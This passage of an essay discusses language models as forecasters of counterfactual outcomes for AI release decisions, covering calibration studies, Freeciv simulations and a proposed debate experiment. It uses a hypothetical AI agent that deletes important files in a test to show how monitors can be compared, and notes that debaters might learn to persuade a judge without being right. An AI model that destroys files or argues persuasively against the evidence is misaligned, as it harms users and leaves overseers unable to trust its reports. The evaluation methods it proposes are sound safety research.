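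The models also tended to give wider ranges for effects that turned out harder to predict, whereas confident people in DellaVigna and Vivalt's data were less accurate. An overseer who will never see the outcome needs an adviser that expresses more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong. This ability is recent or uneven, though. GPT-5.1's ranges were supposed to contain 80% of results but contained only 65.3%.

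Models have more trouble predicting how an effect varies than predicting the main effect. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested models on 276 field experiments and achieved about 78% accuracy, according to *The AI interviewer*. That article also describes a project in which GPT-4 stood in for the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Managers deciding whether to delay a particular launch need to know about interactions, because a delay may help a model with one kind of fault much more than a model with another.

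### Running the other branch

A trial shows what happens on average. Seeing what a different choice would have led to in one particular case requires running that case twice, which is possible in a simulation.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* to test methods for judging what would have happened in different circumstances, because the lessons people draw from past failures often depend on such judgments. There was already reason to doubt these judgments. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found, among other problems, self-serving biases in their counterfactual reasoning.

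Because nobody can re-run history, IARPA's FOCUS programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Tetlock's research on counterfactuals used the strategy game Civilization V and a form of chess in which players can't see all of their opponent's pieces. This work was probably part of FOCUS, although IARPA's summary of the programme doesn't name a game. According to the summary, FOCUS helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but without accuracy figures it is hard to tell how much they improved.

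Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use a similar game, Freeciv, to test AI forecasters. They save a game at turn 60, give the forecaster a report on each civilisation's cities, technology and treasury, and ask what will be true at turns between 90 and 270. To test forecasts about an intervention, they copy the saved game, make one change, such as turning a civilisation into a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and let the copy run. They can then score a forecast of P(Y|do(X)) against the outcome in the altered copy, because they made the change regardless of what the players would have done.

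Information about the change improved the forecasts of all nine models that the researchers compared in detail, by an average of between 0.013 and 0.062. These gains are small, and the models weren't good at ordinary questions about the game either. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. The best of the nine was GPT-5.1, so current models may do better.

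Lee and colleagues suggest running the same saved game many times with new random numbers, which would show how likely each outcome was. An experimenter could instead keep the original random numbers and change only the action, which would show what would have happened in that particular game. This is Pearl's method for counterfactuals, except that the experimenter doesn't have to infer the background factors, because the computer has stored them. If models A and B fit an incident equally well, one such run would show whether a delay would have prevented it.

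The method requires each event to keep its own random number. If a delay uses one extra number in its first week, every later event gets a different one, and the two runs will differ because of luck as well as the decision.

Developers can re-run software and AI agents in much the same way. Suppose an AI agent deletes important files during a test, and managers ask whether a stricter monitor would have prevented it. If the developer saved the agent's memory and the state of the computer just before the deletion, it can re-run the test from that point 200 times with each monitor. If the agent deletes the files in 60 runs with the old monitor and 10 with the stricter one, the stricter monitor lowers the chance of deletion from about 30% to about 5%.

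One run with each monitor wouldn't be enough, because language models can respond differently to the same input. When Vivalt sent identical forecasting requests twice, the two sets of answers differed, though their average correlation was 0.97. The developer also can't copy and restart users, attackers or the news, so it can test a monitor this way more easily than a launch date.

### From trials and games to one decision

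An adviser that forecasts trials or games well may still be bad at forecasting the consequences of a delayed release. In Lee and colleagues' data, models that did better on the game also tended to do better on real-world questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across 30 models. Game scores correlated about as strongly with a general measure of AI capability, so the link may only show that stronger models do better at both. The comparison also used ordinary forecasts rather than forecasts about interventions.

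Skill also varies with the subject. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that giving models recent news made their forecasts more accurate in some domains and less accurate in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, report a more serious failure in statistical models that predict people's behaviour from language models' numerical representations of text. Under new experimental conditions, some predictions reversed the true relationship, and standard checks gave no warning. Asking a language model for a forecast is a different method, but checking its forecasts on familiar cases could miss the same sort of failure.

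Overall calibration can also hide a weakness of this kind. Suppose an adviser gives ranges that are supposed to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contain it 90% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions, but never on the remaining tenth, which are all of one kind. Overall, 81% of results fall inside the ranges, so the adviser looks well calibrated. If the release decision is a question of the kind the adviser always gets wrong, the overall figure is no reason to trust the adviser. Developers can look for such gaps by testing advisers on subjects left out of training, but when a model is more capable than any before it, there are no earlier cases to test on.

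Current models' forecasts are probably useful for estimating the average effect of a policy that resembles ones researchers have already tested. Managers have less reason to rely on these forecasts for the release decision, which concerns a single model and may depend on reasons the adviser doesn't know.

### A debate about a hidden branch

None of these experiments has tested whether debate helps a judge decide what an untaken option would have led to. An experimenter could do so by combining debates with saved simulations:

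1. Run several hundred simulated worlds up to a decision, and save each one. In each world, a simulated manager chooses an option, sometimes because of a private warning.
2. Continue each world under the chosen option, and give the records to the debaters and the judge.
3. Ask whether a certain outcome would have occurred under the other option. Two AIs argue opposite sides, and the judge states a probability.
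4. Return to the saved world, run the other option, and score the judge's probability against the outcome.

Running the untaken option last prevents leaks of its result, because the result doesn't exist during the debate. The debaters shouldn't have access to the simulator, or they could run that option themselves. Other judges should answer the same questions after reading only the records, or after hearing one adviser argue for a randomly chosen side. If judges were right 60% of the time with one adviser and 70% with a debate, the experimenter would need about 360 verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

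The experimenter should also vary what the records contain. If they include the manager's warnings, an honest debater can expose the confounder, and debate should help. If nobody recorded the warnings, the debaters will have to argue about how common they were. The experimenter could build worlds like models A and B, with records that fit two explanations equally well. An ideal judge who began at 50% would stay there. If real judges became confident in either explanation, the debaters would have persuaded them of something the evidence doesn't support.

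A further version would train the debaters on the judge's verdicts while keeping the results of the untaken options out of training. If the judge's probabilities became more accurate, that would be direct evidence that competing for her verdict rewards honesty on such questions. If she instead became more confident and less accurate, the debaters would have learned to persuade her without being right.

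A success in Freeciv would be limited evidence about real launches, because the game is simple and its computer opponents follow fixed rules. A failure would be more informative, because real launches leave less complete records than the game does. If debate misleads a judge in the game, the judge would probably do no better on a real launch.
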